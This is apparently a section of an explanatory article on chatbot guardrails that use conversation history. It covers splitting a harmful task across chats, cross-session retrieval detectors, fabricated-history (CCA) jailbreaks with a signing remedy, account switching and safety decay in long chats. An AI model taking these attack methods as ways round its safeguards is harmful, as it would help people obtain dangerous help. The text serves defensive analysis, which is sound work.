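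A rough calculation shows why keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the latest ones. Suppose a user has sent 400 messages and 20 of them are pieces of a harmful task. The last 30 messages would contain one or two pieces on average. If the scores for the pieces and for the other messages follow two bell curves that give an AUC of 0.76, the 30 highest-scoring messages would contain about six pieces. But the other 24 would be harmless, and the second classifier would have to find the pattern in the full set of 30. Brown and colleagues found that false positives still rose significantly when an attacker's messages were mostly harmless.

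The design also disadvantages people who use a service a lot. Any account with enough messages fills its 30 places, so after a few years the quarry safety officer's record would consist of the 30 most alarming questions she ever asked. A sliding window drops old messages whether they count for or against the user, but this record keeps mainly those that count against the user. The novelist's record, for example, would probably leave out the message that mentions her novel, because that message isn't suspicious.

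The test can't show how often that would matter. Brown and colleagues built each artificial user from 10 to 400 randomly drawn messages. The harmful messages came from a small set of difficult questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the harmless ones came from questions that models answer. The detector may therefore have learned to detect a concentration of suspicious questions rather than a plan.

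### Linking questions from separate chats

Another approach searches past messages for ones that could belong to the same project. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration in three different chats. An ordinary search model may not connect these questions because it looks for similar wording and topics.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small search model to make that connection. During training, it learned to give similar embeddings to two questions from the same project, even when their subjects differed, and different embeddings to questions from other projects. For a new message q_t, the system finds the K stored messages q_j with the highest

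cos(f(q_t), f(q_j))

where f is the search model. A language model then reads the new message together with those K messages, infers what task they might serve, and labels it harmful or harmless.

The table shows recall when Llama 3.1 8B made the final judgement on reworded questions. For the last column, Liao and colleagues skipped the search and supplied other pieces of the same task, chosen at random, which a real service couldn't do.

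| Earlier messages supplied | Ordinary search model | Trained search model | True pieces of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 49.5% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 66.0% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

Precision stayed between 91% and 95% throughout. If half the test questions came from harmful tasks, the trained search model's precision of 91.2% with five messages would mean a false-positive rate of about 7%.

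The results from Liao and colleagues support their claim that retrieval is "the dominant lever" only up to a point. With five messages retrieved, perfect search would give the judge five true pieces of each harmful task, but recall would rise by only one percentage point and the judge would still miss 22.5% of the tasks. Changing the judge mattered more. With the same trained search model, Qwen3-14B as judge caught only 58.5% of the tasks.

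The search is also less accurate when other projects contain similar-looking questions. Liao and colleagues hid the test questions among 50,000 real chat messages, and the trained model's top result came from the right project 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five similar-looking questions from other projects for each test question. In the hardest version of the test, the top results from the five search models they compared were correct 88.0% to 95.7% of the time for questions from harmless projects, but only 51.3% to 62.2% of the time for questions from harmful ones. The first piece of supporting evidence for a harmful question therefore often came from a different project.

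An operator has to decide whose messages to search. Storing everyone's messages together could reveal connections between accounts that a separate store for each account would miss, but it could also combine a chemistry student's question with a stranger's and wrongly suggest a plot. Liao and colleagues acknowledge the risk of blocking harmless users this way and present their system as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a complete defence. Either kind of store also makes monitoring more intrusive.

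OpenAI carries some information from one chat to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. In internal tests across several conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm.

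The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more, because a mistake in a note can affect conversations in which the user said nothing to cause it, and the user may not know why the model has become cautious.

OpenAI limits this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Someone who talked about wanting to hurt people and asked about explosives the next day seems to fall within the current scope. The first user in the explosives example shows no distress or hostility, so his early chats would add little to a summary.

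### Several accounts and several providers

All of these methods except a shared store depend on recognising the same person. Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could switch between accounts, but note that this takes effort, may require new payment or verification details, and can look unusual. They suggest that providers could ask for stronger proof of identity, as banks do. OpenAI says that when it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Stricter identity checks would make these accounts easier to detect but would also exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

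One company's identity checks don't cover what a person asks another company's model. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it shared intelligence from the operations it disrupted with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. This can help another provider recognise a known group, but the sharing happens after an investigation, so it can't connect two halves of a request while both conversations are in progress. A live record shared by every provider could do that, but it would give one system access to a huge number of private conversations. It would still miss questions to a model running on the user's own computer.

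### A history that never happened

Many services let the developer's program send the whole conversation with each request, as the Claude interface does by default. The guardrail then depends on the program to send a true record. SecurityWeek's *New CCA Jailbreak Method Works Against Most AI Models* reported that two Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that a made-up conversation history could get most of the leading models they tested to break their rules.

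The more weight a contextual guardrail gives to earlier turns, the more a false history can mislead it. For example, a rule that detects when a user returns to a refused request can't work if the refusal is missing from the transcript. An activation probe has the same weakness, because the model computes its activations from whatever text it receives.

The researchers proposed two remedies. One is for the provider to keep the conversation on its own servers, as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot do. The user's program sends only the new message, and the guardrail reads the provider's copy of the earlier messages. The provider then has to store the conversation, which some business customers don't allow.

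The other remedy is to sign the record. In one simple scheme, the provider has a secret key K and calculates a short code after each turn:

a_t = MAC_K(c, t, u_t, r_t, a_(t−1))

MAC stands for message authentication code, which nobody can practically calculate without the key. The letter c identifies the conversation, u_t and r_t are the user's message and the model's reply at turn t, and a_(t−1) is the code from the turn before. The user's program stores the transcript and the latest code and sends both back with the next message. The provider then recalculates every code from the first turn. If someone has changed a word at turn 2, the codes for that turn and all later turns will be different. The provider needs to store only the key, so this could suit a customer who doesn't want the provider to keep any text.

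A valid code proves that the conversation with the provider's model took place as recorded. It doesn't prove that anything the user wrote was true, or that the record is complete. If a user submits only the first four turns of a six-turn conversation, with the code for turn 4, the code is still valid. The provider could detect the missing turns only if it had stored how far the conversation had gone. Even then, it would need a rule for users who go back and edit a message for ordinary reasons.

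Developers also change histories for legitimate reasons. They shorten long conversations, replace old turns with a summary, or write sample exchanges to show the model what style they want. A provider that rejected every unsigned turn would break their applications. A better approach is probably to accept unsigned turns but give them no more authority than anything else the user types, even when they are presented as the model's earlier replies.

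Neither remedy helps much with open models. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers suggested building signature checks into how these models process input, but someone who controls the computer running the model may be able to remove them.

### Very long conversations

After several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

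This describes the protected model. A separate guardrail doesn't take part in the conversation, so a long exchange can't weaken it in quite the same way. But it may miss signs of an attack among harmless text if it reads the whole conversation, and it loses the early turns if it reads only a sliding window.

A summary avoids both problems only if it keeps the details that will matter later. A user's remark that he works near a particular building may look trivial at turn 3 but matter a great deal at turn 60, and whoever writes the summary at turn 30 has to guess whether to include it. One remedy is to keep the original text as well and search it when a later message raises suspicion, but this takes more storage and computation and brings back the search errors that Liao and colleagues found.

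OpenAI has reported progress since its 2025 statement, saying that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations about mental health, according to The Decoder. If 95% is the share of whole conversations without a mistake, about one in 20 goes wrong. If it is the share of single replies and the errors are independent, a conversation with 20 difficult replies would have only a 36% chance of containing no mistake (0.95^20).

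The update that introduced safety summaries also included new training for single conversations. OpenAI says that in long single conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, the category closer to explosives. It doesn't give the rates themselves. From a starting rate of 40%, a 50% improvement could mean 60% if the increase is relative, or 90% if it is in percentage points. OpenAI also designed the tests itself, around high-risk situations, so they don't show how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken.

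### Identical messages, different purposes

Even with a complete, genuine and short record, a guardrail can't determine what the user is thinking. For example, two people might each send a chatbot the same single message.

| Who is asking | Entire conversation | Purpose | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry safety officer | "What are the rules for storing explosives?" | To protect her staff | s |
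| Would-be attacker | "What are the rules for storing explosives?" | To hide a stolen supply | s |

A classifier that reads the whole conversation must still give identical text the same score, like the per-message filter in the garage example. Even a perfect classifier could only estimate p, the share of people sending this exact conversation who mean harm. More turns help only if the attacker and the safety officer write different things, and the attacker has an incentive to write what the safety officer would.

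The provider therefore needs one rule for both of them. Let H be the harm if someone with a harmful purpose gets the answer, and B the cost of refusing someone with a legitimate one. As in the earlier comparison of full answers and refusals, refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

If H equals B, the provider should refuse only when more than half the people asking mean harm. The threshold falls to about one in 1,000 if H is 1,000 times B, and to about one in a million if H is a million times B. Nobody knows p precisely for an ordinary-looking question, but H can vary so much from one answer to another that it will often determine whether to refuse.

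H should count only the harm from information the person couldn't easily find elsewhere. Storage rules are public and exist to prevent accidents, so the chatbot should answer both people. Usable instructions for building a device could help someone kill many people, so it should refuse both, even if nearly everyone who asks has a good reason. The novelist loses little because her scene doesn't need working instructions, but a quarry engineer with a technical question may lose more. Verified access can help him because a checked identity is evidence from outside the text. That evidence lowers p but doesn't make it zero.

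This approach depends on judging severity correctly, which is also difficult. OpenAI wrote in the same 2025 statement that its systems usually failed to block content they should have blocked because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity.

Conversation history still matters under a rule based on severity. A user who states a harmful aim raises p, and earlier answers can raise H, because the next reply may supply the last missing part. If those earlier answers came from another chat or another company's model, the guardrail will underestimate H and may let that part through.
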